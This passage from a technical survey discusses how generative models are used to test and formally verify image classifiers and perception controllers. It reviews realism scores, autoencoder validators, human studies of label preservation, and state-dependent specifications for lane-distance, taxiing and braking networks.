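Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, examined the neglected areas by training an autoencoder with two latent coordinates on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. The latent vector (−4.2, −5.2), which lies away from the training codes, decoded to a shape that shared some features with these digits but resembled none of them. In an autoencoder for 0s and 1s, a point where the two classes meet decoded to a mixture of both. At the edge of the 1s, an area with few training codes decoded to acceptable diagonal 1s. Whether such areas appeared depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and some disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next.

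### Scores for whole sets of images

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet distance between a set of real images and a set of generated ones. A pretrained classifier turns every image into a list of features. The method summarises each set by the averages of its features and by how they vary together, then treats both summaries as bell curves and computes the distance between the curves. With a single feature, the result is

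(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages and s₁ and s₂ the two standard deviations.

The score is computed for a whole set of images and doesn't show whether any single image is faulty. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1, and one faulty image among 50,000 lies 10 away from the average. That image moves the average by only 0.0002 and the standard deviation by 0.001. The score can also miss gaps between separate groups of real images. If half of the real images have the feature value −1 and half have 1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Generated values from a standard normal distribution have the same average and standard deviation, so the measured distance is zero even though most of them lie where there are no real values. For this reason, Tanielian and colleagues consider the score unsuited to disconnected data.

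Precision and recall measure two different kinds of failure. Tanielian and colleagues use a version that draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall swaps the roles of real and generated images, giving the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball around a generated image.

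| GAN trained on handwritten digits | Precision | Recall | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 91.2% | 93.7% | 24.3 |
| The 80% of samples with the gentlest slopes | 93.3% | 91.8% | 33.1 |

Discarding the steepest fifth of the samples made the rest more precise but worsened the Fréchet distance, so the choice of generator for a certificate could depend on which score is used. Even in the more precise version, about one in fifteen sampled digits fell outside the real data by that measure.

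Unlike the Fréchet distance, precision classifies each generated image, but the ball around an isolated real image can be so large that it includes unrealistic images. If real images lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and k is 1, the ball around the image at 10 stretches from 2 to 18. A generated image at 6 then counts as precise, even though it lies in the middle of the gap between real images.

### Scores for single images

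A certificate needs a criterion for judging each image, and the most obvious one is the image's probability under a good model of the data. Theis explains why this fails. If a program simulates tosses of a coin very slightly biased towards heads, the most probable sequence is all heads, which anyone would take for a fault in the program. One can instead require the probability to be close to its usual value. With a fair coin, however, every sequence of a given length has the same probability, so ten tails in a row pass as easily as a mixed sequence. Densities of continuous quantities also change with the units and scales used for the data.

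Theis proposes a score that also takes account of how simple the image is:

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. For 100 fair tosses, −log₂ P is 100 bits whatever the outcome. A sequence of 100 heads needs only a short program, perhaps 20 bits, which gives a U of 80 and marks the sequence as suspicious. A typical sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its U is near zero. No algorithm can compute K in general, and Theis offers the formula as a standard for judging practical scores, not as a tool.

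Software testers have built checks called automated validators from autoencoders, on the assumption that an autoencoder rebuilds familiar images better than strange ones. Dola and colleagues' validator, DAIV, uses an autoencoder whose decoder returns an average and a spread for each pixel, and it scores an image by the probability of the original under those values. To set the threshold, the tester picks another dataset to stand for invalid inputs, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. DAIV then uses the threshold that best separates the two datasets, as measured by the F-measure, which balances the invalid images it accepts against the valid ones it rejects.

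Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed SelfOracle to warn a self-driving car when conditions no longer resemble its training. In simulated drives, it predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road up to six seconds ahead, with a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions. It scores each image by the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, averaged over all pixels. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the scores of the training images and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as one in a thousand, would exceed it, so it needs no examples of invalid images.

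SelfOracle's threshold therefore controls only how often an ordinary image raises an alarm, while DAIV's also accounts for one kind of bad image that the tester has chosen. Neither method learns from a cross between a 0 and a 6. On one batch of altered house numbers in Riccio and Tonella's study, DAIV accepted 51% and SelfOracle 99%, and they attribute most of the difference to how the two autoencoders were trained. Human studies have separately measured how well the validators agree with people.

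Averaging the error over pixels also hides small details that decide a label. In a 28 by 28 pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing ten pixels of an arrowhead by 0.5 each produces the same mean squared error as changing every pixel by 0.056. The first change can erase the arrowhead and turn a sign into a plain stripe, while the second would leave the sign readable.

Bouman and Heskes show that reconstruction error can fail completely. The shape at (−4.2, −5.2) had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. The cross between a 0 and a 1 had an error of 0.022, compared with a training minimum of 1.61. A validator based on this score would have accepted both shapes ahead of every training digit.

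Suppose an autoencoder with one latent number is trained only on pairs of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). It can store the number and write it out twice, so it rebuilds (1000, 1000) as perfectly as its training data. Many deeper networks also behave linearly far from the data, because beyond a certain point no more units switch on or off. Bouman and Heskes found that bounded output layers made such failures less severe but did not remove them.

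This is a particular problem for latent regions because every image the decoder makes already has a short code. If the encoder recovers that code, the reconstruction error is close to zero, however strange the image. DAIV and SelfOracle use their own autoencoders, which may reconstruct such images poorly and so detect them. But these autoencoders train on the same kind of data as the generator, so there is no guarantee that they will.

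A GAN comes with a detector of its own, the discriminator. If p(x) is the density of real images at x and q(x) that of generated images, the ideal discriminator of an ordinary GAN returns

p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The score compares the two densities and doesn't measure realism by itself. An image with p = 0.001 and q = 0.002 scores 0.33. An image a million times less likely in reality, with p = 10⁻⁹, scores 0.67 if q is half as large. The second image scores higher because the generator makes it even less often than it occurs in reality. Theis notes that the ideal critic always depends on the generator under test. A trained discriminator only approximates this critic, and its training included hardly any images from the outer corners of a latent box.

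### From sampled scores to every point

If a perfect judge approves the images of 10,000 random latent vectors from a region, the judge can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of the region gives bad images. In the box with 128 coordinates, the neighbourhood of the outermost corner takes up a far smaller share than that, and so may a steep crossing between two islands. Approving more samples lowers the 0.03% bound, but never to zero.

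A single bad image can block an invariance proof, however improbable it is, and a verifier that looks for counterexamples searches for exactly such images. Low probability is therefore reassuring only if bad images just have to be rare in use. Theis describes the same problem for realism scores in general, where a score that catches the faults in a given collection of images often fails once an optimiser searches for images that satisfy it.

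Bouman and Heskes suggest searching the latent space for vectors that decode to strange images with a low reconstruction error. A simple grid was enough in two dimensions, and they propose following the gradient of the error in larger latent spaces. Finding such a vector in a latent region proves that the validator has a blind spot there, but a failed search doesn't rule one out.

A verifier could also prove that a validator accepts every image from a region, or use the validator's acceptance as a condition in the main proof, much as Xie and colleagues use their second network. Either proof would cover the points that sampling misses, but it would carry over the validator's mistakes.

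## How often generated images keep their label in human studies

A certificate over a latent region requires the generated images to keep their labels. Several groups of software testers have asked people whether test images made from labelled ones do so.

### How such a study runs

The tester begins with a seed, a labelled image or latent vector that the classifier gets right. A program then alters the seed until the classifier changes its answer. Maryam and colleagues do this in latent space with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best ones so far:

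1. Make 25 copies of the seed's latent vector and add a little random noise to every coordinate of each copy.
2. Generate the 25 images and score each one by the classifier's confidence in the seed's class minus its highest confidence in any other class.
3. If the lowest score is negative, the classifier has changed its answer. Stop and keep that image.
4. Otherwise keep the ten lowest-scoring vectors, and refill the group by splicing pairs of them together and adding fresh noise.
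5. Double the noise if the best score hasn't improved, and return it to its original size if it has. Repeat for up to 250 rounds.

A generated image, like a verifier's counterexample, may reveal a real error in the network, no longer match its label, or be meaningless. To find out which, people look at the image and either name its class or say that it shows none.

### Early checks on attacks

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, searched the latent space of a GAN that takes the requested digit as an input, looking for handwritten digits that would fool two classifiers with proven resistance to pixel noise. They made 1,000 images per digit for each classifier. Five online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each image or marked it "N/A".

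The majority of workers saw the requested digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The rates were only 48.3% and 57.3% for requested 1s, but above 96% for 8s. Carelessness can't explain much of the disagreement, because the workers' majority votes matched the recorded labels of 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits.

The search's score also rewarded images that a separate classifier recognised as the requested digit, and a penalty kept the latent vector close to its random starting point. Without these terms, the images might well have kept their label less often.

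*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that at least two of three workers gave the true label for 99.2% of 4,800 altered pictures of scenes and objects. The rate was 99.7% when the attack changed only fine detail, which barely altered the picture, and 98.7% when it made coarser style changes.

### Five test generators compared

Riccio and Tonella were the first to compare several test generators on whether people accept their images and still see the original class. They ran five tools on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet. Every search on the two digit datasets started from a 5, and every ImageNet search started from a pizza. Each tool made 100 images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet.

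On Mechanical Turk, 220 people took part, and two of them judged each image. For the digits, they could choose any of the ten classes or say that the image showed no digit. For ImageNet, they could choose either pizza or the class that the classifier had named, or say that the image showed "another real-world object" or no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella discarded every image on which the two judges disagreed about validity. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is the share of the remaining images that people considered valid, and the second is the share of valid images that still showed the seed's class.

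| Tool | What it alters | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding slight noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels, by changing the light or adding patches | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DeepJanus | The digit's outline, stored as a vector drawing | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |
| Feature Perturbations | The output of a generator's first layers | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
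| Sinvad | The latent vector | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |

Sinvad's search produces the images most like those in a latent region. On the house numbers, the two judges agreed about 74 of its 100 images and accepted 67 of those as house numbers, but only about six of the 67 still showed a 5. Most of its images were therefore valid house numbers that had changed to a different number, and the classifier may have been right about many of them.

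The ImageNet result is based on very few images. The judges agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images and accepted six, five of which still showed a pizza. Feature Perturbations used the same generator, BigGAN, and all 20 of its images still showed a pizza. But even if all 20 images in a random sample keep their label, the true rate could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad does badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it lets the generator's internal values leave the range seen in training. This may explain the meaningless ImageNet pictures, but it explains less about the lost labels, because Feature Perturbations also lost about half the labels on both kinds of digit. Limiting internal values can keep an image looking like a digit even when it no longer shows the original digit.

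Some of the house-number images probably lose their label because the photographs are hard to read. They are only 32 pixels wide and often include neighbouring digits. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, yet people read half of its valid house numbers as something other than a 5. The comparison includes no unaltered house numbers, so it doesn't show how often people misread a real 5. Poor photographs can't be the only reason for Sinvad's 9%, because the pixel-based tools' rates are much higher.

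### Automated validators miss changed labels

Riccio and Tonella also ran DAIV and SelfOracle, the two validators based on reconstruction, on the same images. On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, but agreement for a single tool and dataset ranged from 11% to 100%.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including the four Sinvad images that both judges rejected. On handwritten digits, however, DeepXplore often left the background slightly grey, and each validator rejected at least 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people could read.

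The results for Sinvad's house numbers are more worrying for anyone who wants to filter a latent region automatically. Both validators accepted all of the images, and people judged 90% of them valid, but only 9% of the valid images had kept their label. A clear 3 made from a 5 closely resembles the training data, so a validator can accept it even though its label has changed.

### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

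Maryam and colleagues used the same search algorithm with three kinds of generator (autoencoders, GANs and a diffusion model) so that differences between tools wouldn't affect the comparison. The tasks were handwritten digits, house numbers, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, ImageNet teddy bears and ImageNet pizzas. For the autoencoders, each seed was the encoding of a real photograph. The GANs and the diffusion model started from a random latent vector, with the class given as an extra input or in a text prompt. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on each dataset.

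For each combination of task and generator, the researchers made 100 seeds and discarded those the classifier got wrong. They ran the search twice, first with noise of one ten-thousandth of the range of latent values, then with noise ten times as large. Two people again judged each of the 364 images. The table shows how many of the valid images kept their label.

| Task | Starting noise | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
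|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 20 |
| Handwritten digits | Large | 36 of 73 | 42 of 67 | 12 of 35 |
| House numbers | Small | 7 of 17 | 5 of 11 | 15 of 26 |
| House numbers | Large | 8 of 26 | 15 of 30 | 4 of 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 5 of 17 | 4 of 21 | 29 of 47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 4 of 12 | 5 of 22 | 37 of 54 |
| Teddy bears | Small | 9 of 11 | 23 of 63 | 39 of 79 |
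| Teddy bears | Large | 9 of 14 | 23 of 71 | 46 of 82 |
| Pizzas | Small | 21 of 23 | 36 of 77 | 65 of 70 |
| Pizzas | Large | 15 of 20 | 44 of 86 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model did best on pizzas, where 92.86% of the valid images kept their label with small noise and 86.30% with large noise. On teddy bears, the same kind of model reached only 49% and 56%. Both classes come from ImageNet and the search was the same, so a high rate for one class is weak evidence of a high rate for another.

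Giving the GANs the class as a separate input didn't guarantee images of that class either, even though the search kept every latent coordinate within its training range. People saw a teddy bear in only about a third of the GAN's valid teddy bear images. The ImageNet GAN was a BigGAN, like the one in Riccio and Tonella's study. About half of its valid pizza images kept their label, whereas all 20 from Feature Perturbations did. The classifiers also differed, but this gap suggests that how a search moves through a generator matters as much as the generator.

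Across all tasks and generators, 55% of the valid images kept their label with small starting noise and 53% with large, so larger starting noise didn't clearly change more labels. These figures don't show how distance in latent space affects labels, because the table gives only the size of the noise at the start. If a coordinate ranges from −4 to 4, the small noise has a typical size of 0.0008, and ten doublings in a row raise it to 0.8, so a search that started with small noise may have ended far from the seed. An engineer choosing the width of a box would need to know how often images keep their label at each distance from the seed, which the published results don't include.

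Across all 30 rows of results for single generators, the search found 1,819 images that changed the classifier's answer. Of these, 634 (35%) were real errors, 543 (30%) showed a different class, and 642 (35%) were images that both judges rejected or on which they disagreed. These shares depend on the tasks that Maryam and colleagues chose, so they are a rough guide to what such a search returns, not general rates. Counting every changed answer as an error would have overstated the number of errors almost threefold here.

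### Two studies from 2026

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, steer a frozen diffusion model with a second, trainable network. For each new image, they adjust this network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, while penalizing pixel changes from the starting image. They compare this method with Mimicry, which mixes the latent vectors of a GAN, and with Maryam and colleagues' diffusion generator.

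Judges rated each image's realism from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0 to 1. The judges also said whether the image contained the original class, or answered "unsure".

| Generator | Label kept | Realism | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperNet-Adaptation | 78.7% | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 28.7% | 0.388 | 7.5% |
| Maryam and colleagues' diffusion generator | 46.3% | 0.438 | 7.5% |

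The samples were small. Judges saw 20 images from each of the first two generators, covering ten ImageNet classes, and only four from the last. One set of images had 11 judges and the other had 9. Fleiss' kappa was 0.336, which Weissl and colleagues call fair agreement. Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

HyperNet-Adaptation may keep more labels because it changes the pictures less. Its images had a structural similarity of 0.74 to 0.78 to their starting pictures, where 1 means identical, while Mimicry's had about 0.2. The other diffusion generator fell between them in both similarity and the share of labels kept. Latent regions are usually meant to cover large changes, so HyperNet-Adaptation's higher rate may not carry over to them.

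Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested whether labels survive better near the middle of the latent space. They replaced each latent vector w of a GAN with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average latent vector. With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0.6 the vector loses 40% of its distance from the average. Two people looked at 25 images that had fooled the classifier at each setting, and decided whether each was a valid example of its class. They talked through their disagreements until they agreed.

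| Images | ψ = 1 | ψ = 0.8 | ψ = 0.7 | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11 of 25 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| Clothing | 23 of 25 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 of 25 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 16 |

Moving towards the average helped with digits and probably a little with CIFAR-10. The counts go up and down between neighbouring settings, as expected with 25 images, so they don't identify a best value of ψ. The accepted digits also became more alike, as the average visual difference between them fell from 0.194 at ψ = 1 to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. A latent region near the average may therefore keep its label more often, but it would also cover less of the variation in real digits.

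### Why these rates don't describe a certified region

In all the results above, people judged only images that had changed the classifier's answer. A region with an invariance certificate contains no such images. If the true class of an image changes within the region, the classifier's answer stays the same, so a search for changed answers never returns that image.

This selection can raise or lower the rate. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 random images from a box, and 100 of them have changed class. A good classifier changes its answer on 95 of these and errs on 50 of the other 9,900. People then judge only those 145 images and find that 50, or 34%, have kept their label. In another box, 1,000 of the 10,000 images have changed class. A poor classifier changes its answer on only 50 of these and errs on 450 of the other 9,000. People then find that 450 of 500 images, or 90%, have kept their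 label. The second box has ten times as many class changes but a much higher rate, and people never see 950 of its changed images.

The tools don't sample images at random, so the true bias is harder to work out. Some evidence suggests that the bias depends on the classifier. Riccio and Tonella cite their earlier study, in which images that fooled a good network were more likely to be invalid than images that fooled a poor one. The search has to go further to change the answer of a network that makes few mistakes on ordinary images.

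*Defuse* (2021) describes a study that asked people about generated images from inside and outside the parts of the latent space where a classifier fails. Annotators agreed less about the images from inside those parts, which suggests they were more ambiguous. The difference was small and agreement was generally high, so selection may matter less in some tasks than in the invented example.

Dropping disputed images also raises the reported rates. Riccio and Tonella report 83% for Sinvad on ImageNet, which is five of the six valid images on which the judges agreed. Those five are 25% of all 20 images. Two people are most likely to disagree about images near the border between classes, and those are the images that most need a decision for a certificate. Maryam and colleagues avoid part of this problem by dividing by all the images that fooled the classifier, so a disputed image lowers their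 validity rate as much as a rejected one. Their rates therefore aren't comparable with Riccio and Tonella's.

The choice of seeds also matters. In Song and colleagues' study, the share of images that kept the requested digit ranged from 48% to 97% for the same classifier, depending on the digit. Riccio and Tonella used only 5s and pizzas as seeds.

### Measuring a region directly

None of the studies above chose regions first, as a verifier's user does, and then showed people images from each region regardless of the classifier's output. Researchers would have to do this to learn how often class changes occur in certified regions.

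Judges should be able to name any class, say that the image shows none, or say that they can't tell. Asking whether a picture still contains a pizza is easier but suggests the answer. Each image needs enough judges to show when they disagree, and the study should report the images they disagree on. Judges should also see unaltered photographs, to measure how many labels people miss anyway, and the generator's reconstructions of those photographs, to measure how many labels are lost before the latent vector is moved.

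People would have to judge realism separately from the label. Weissl and colleagues asked their judges about realism, but the judges rated the general look of a picture. To judge realism for a certificate, people would have to know what the deployed camera's pictures look like.

A study should report how many images changed class and how many regions contain at least one such image. If 1% of a region's images have changed class, 100 random images will include at least one of them only 63% of the time, so the study would also need a search that tries to change the class without changing the classifier's answer. Testing several box widths around the same photographs would show where class changes begin to appear.

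## Specifications whose correct output changes across the region

An invariance specification requires the same output across a whole region, so it is wrong wherever the correct output differs. If we know how the correct output depends on the generator's inputs, the specification can state that dependence instead. This is easiest for a measured quantity such as a distance, because many generators take that quantity as an input.

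### Comparing the output with the requested state

Let G(s, z) be the image that a generator makes from a state s, such as the distance to the car ahead, and free latents z, which stand for everything else in the picture. A *state-dependent specification* limits the network's error:

|f(G(s, z)) − s| ≤ δ for every s in S and every z in Z.

S and Z are the ranges that the certificate covers, and δ is the largest error allowed. If S runs from 10 to 14 metres, a specification that compares every output with the fixed value 12 needs a δ of at least 2 metres, because even a perfect estimator returns 10 at one end and 14 at the other. The state-dependent version can have a much smaller δ over the same range.

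A verifier that bounds s and the output separately can overestimate the error. Even if f(G(s, z)) always equals s, both lie between 10 and 14, and subtracting one range from the other gives an error anywhere between −4 and 4 metres. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that avoids this. Its designers added a connection that carries the inputs past the network to its output, followed by a layer that combines inputs and outputs, so the verifier can bound the difference like any other output.

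Cutting S into narrow cells also works. If every output for a cell lies within 0.5 metres of the cell's midpoint, and the cell is 0.2 metres wide, no error in the cell exceeds 0.6 metres.

### The distance to a lane marking

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, proved a property of this kind for a network that estimates a vehicle's distance from a lane marking. They took 10,000 pictures from a driving simulator, reduced each to 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels, and recorded the vehicle's distance d from the marking and its angle θ to it. They used these pictures to train both the distance estimator and, separately, a decoder that draws a picture from d and θ.

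A solver checked whether the estimate lies within 0.25 metres of d on a grid of 400 cells, covering distances from 0.37 to 3 metres to the left of the line and a range of angles. In 208 hours of computation, it proved this for 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided.

An estimator that ignores the image can't get such a result. The grid has 20 distance columns, each about 0.13 metres wide. A constant output is within 0.25 metres of every distance in at most three columns, so it would pass at most 60 of the 400 cells. But a classifier that always outputs "ahead" passes every invariance specification for "ahead".

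In another experiment, Serrano and colleagues erased part of the line in some pictures and gave the decoder one free latent, which controlled the width of the gap after training. With a tolerance of 0.5, the solver verified 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

They measured the decoder's pictures only by their structural similarity to the training pictures, which was 0.823, where 1 means identical. They suggest that software can use the counterexamples without anyone looking at the pictures, because each one is a concrete distance and angle. That is true if the decoder draws the right scene. Otherwise the decoder may have caused the failure, though here the simulator could render the same distance and angle to check.

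### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

The taxiing study by Katz and colleagues has the same kind of generator but doesn't limit the estimator's error. The network estimates the aircraft's position p and heading error θ, and these estimates set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The properties instead require the aircraft to stay on the runway and end up near the centre line.

The generator learned from 10,000 flight simulator pictures of a 200-metre stretch of runway, with positions up to 11 metres off centre and headings up to 30 degrees off. Katz and colleagues divided these positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angle over all the pictures the generator can make, and the equations of motion gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position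 on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small area near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

As with the braking car, these properties are correct whatever the pictures show. The pictures still matter because, in the proof, the controller reacts to them while the aircraft moves according to its state. If the pictures for 3 metres off centre look as if they were taken at 2 metres, the proof covers a controller that misjudges its position in a way the real one may not.

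Katz and colleagues checked their generator more thoroughly than Serrano and colleagues did. They found that the network's estimates had similar errors on real and generated pictures. For each training picture, they also used optimisation to find the closest picture the generator can make for the same state. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. This small error matters because a different heading also changes the line's angle.

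In early verification runs, latent values near the edge of the range often produced pictures with artefacts. Katz and colleagues therefore cut both latents from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square. The closest matches to the training pictures hardly got worse.

### Whether the picture shows the requested state

The specification compares the output with the requested s, but a user cares about what the picture shows. Let D(x) be the distance that a picture x depicts. The triangle inequality gives

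|f(G(s, z)) − D(G(s, z))| ≤ |f(G(s, z)) − s| + |s − D(G(s, z))|.

The certificate bounds only the first term on the right. If it proves that the network's output is within 0.5 metres of the requested distance, and the generator draws cars up to 0.3 metres from that distance, the network's error against the depicted distance can reach 0.8 metres. For example, the request could be 20 metres, the picture could show 19.7 and the network could return 20.5. A perfect network would return 19.7 here, so it would fail a certificate with a tolerance of 0.2 metres.

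The 0.3-metre limit must hold for every s and z, not just on average, and a similarity score doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above the road takes pictures 32 pixels high with a 90-degree field of view. The wheels of a car d metres ahead then touch the road 24/d pixels below the horizon, which is 1.2 pixels at 20 metres and 0.8 at 30 metres. A generator that misplaces the wheels by 0.4 pixels can therefore get the car's distance wrong by 10 metres.

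A proof can also cover the real camera without requiring every generated picture to be right. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, assume that for every real picture taken in state s, the generator can make some picture for s that differs from it by at most ε. For each state s, they then define safety over all pictures within ε of one generated for s. Under their assumption, this set includes every real picture taken in s, so a proof over these sets applies to the real camera.

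The same reasoning applies to a measurement. Suppose f returns a value within δ of s for every picture within ε of any G(s, z). Then f is within δ of the truth on every real picture taken at s, even if some of the generator's pictures for s are badly wrong. Such pictures only make the proof harder. If a picture that the generator makes for 20 metres is identical to a real one taken at 25, a certificate that covers both distances requires an output within δ of each. No output satisfies this if δ is below 2.5 metres, so the proof fails, which reveals the conflict. An invariance specification would not reveal it, because it requires the same answer for both pictures.

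Katz and colleagues' search for the closest generated picture tests this coverage premise. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on new pictures, using generators with 2 to 64 latents, and the average squared error fell quickly as the number of latents grew. But the premise concerns the worst picture in any state and any weather, and an average over test pictures doesn't bound the error on the worst one. The published paper also gives no value for ε.

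Ma and colleagues save computation by verifying only a random sample of starting states. With 2,000 samples and 95% confidence, a standard inequality gives a lower bound on the share of all starting states that are safe, which is the share proved safe in the sample minus √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 2,000)), or about 0.03. If the verifier proves 95% of the sample safe, at least 92% of all starting states are safe, as long as the premise about the generator holds. The 95% confidence accounts for sampling error, not the possibility that the premise is false.

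The method was tested in three simulators and on a model car with a real camera. The car experiment used 400 pictures taken in a miniature city, with the state in each estimated by hand, so the requested states contain human measurement error.

### When two trained networks agree

Another benchmark in the 2025 competition tests whether a network can recover the distance given to a generator. The generator takes a distance and four noise values and generates an image of a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the GAN's discriminator then predicts the distance, along with its usual real-or-fake score. When the generator's inputs stay within small ranges, the predicted distance must fall within a range that has the same centre as the input distance's range and is slightly larger.

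The benchmark's designers present this as a check on the generator. Serrano and colleagues used the same formula to check an estimator. The formula can test the estimator if the generator is right, or the generator if the estimator is right, but a single proof can't establish that both are right.

The error that a verifier bounds is the sum of two others:

f(G(s, z)) − s = [f(G(s, z)) − D(G(s, z))] + [D(G(s, z)) − s].

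Large errors in the generator and the estimator can cancel if they have opposite signs. Suppose someone mounts the range finder that labels the training photographs a metre too far back, so that a car at 19 metres gets the label 20. A generator trained on these labels draws a car at 19 metres for an input of 20, and an estimator trained on them outputs 20 for that picture. The verifier then proves that the error is tiny, even though every estimate on the road is a metre too long.

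A GAN's generator and discriminator are linked by more than shared data, because they train against each other. If the training rewards the generator for images from which the discriminator can recover the requested distance, the two networks could learn to encode distance in a feature unrelated to it in real photographs, such as the brightness of one corner. Including real photographs in the discriminator's training discourages this, but the proof doesn't show whether it was prevented.

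Agreement between the two networks is still some evidence about the world, and it is stronger when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. An estimator that did well on photographs with independently measured distances is a reasonable check on generated pictures that resemble those photographs. For simple scenes, a method that needs no training can provide a third estimate. In the runway pictures, for example, one could fit a straight line to the painted edge and compute the heading from its angle.

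### Better proofs and better pictures

Later work has improved both the verification and the generators. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) mainly improved the verification. The earlier method computed a range of steering angles for each cell and combined it with the cell's range of headings, ignoring how the two depend on each other.

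Suppose a simplified controller corrects half of the heading error at each step, and the error starts between −10 and 10 degrees. After one step the true range is −5 to 5. The corrections also range from −5 to 5, and adding them to the starting range as if the two were independent gives −15 to 15. After two steps the true range is −2.5 to 2.5, while the computed one is −22.5 to 22.5. Cai and colleagues combine the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one network and chain several steps together, so that the verifier can track how each correction depends on the error.

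On the taxiing system, the set of states that the aircraft could end up in was 175% larger with the old method than with the new one. The paper also introduced a braking system whose pictures have 24 times as many values as the taxiing system's. The old method proved no state of the braking system safe, whereas the new method allowed a safety analysis.

Akinwande and colleagues improved both the generated images and the proofs. They use the term "stochastic world models" for their generators with physical latents. For the colour version of the braking task, the only physical latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The table compares these models with the GANs from earlier work on frames not used to train the world models. Pixel error is the root mean square difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

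| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Katz and colleagues' simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

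The braking comparison somewhat favours the world models. Akinwande and colleagues rendered the test frames themselves, while the training data of the braking GANs are unpublished and may come from different scenes. Each GAN also generated only one image per state, with its latents at the centre of their ranges, while the colour world model received the true height of the sun. The taxiing comparison instead favours the simplified GAN, because it was trained on all the frames, including the test frames.

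A pixel error of 0.118 is about 30 brightness levels, while competition benchmarks for pixel noise typically allow one to eight. For the braking scene, the ε in Ma and colleagues' premise would therefore have to be much larger than the noise verifiers usually handle.

The braking results cover 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed.

| Generator and method | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided |
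|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the program had not yet reached. Akinwande and colleagues had also replaced the benchmark's original distance estimator, which uses attention layers, with a simpler one that is easier to verify. The simpler estimator's average error on new frames was 0.384 metres, compared with 0.166 metres for an estimator of the original size.

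The collisions are weak evidence about perception. At full braking, the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from a speed of v it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. The starting states include distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, and in about 31.5% of them the car is too close to stop even with perfect vision. Insufficient braking distance therefore explains most of the roughly 35% of cells with collisions.

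### Class labels that follow the latent variables

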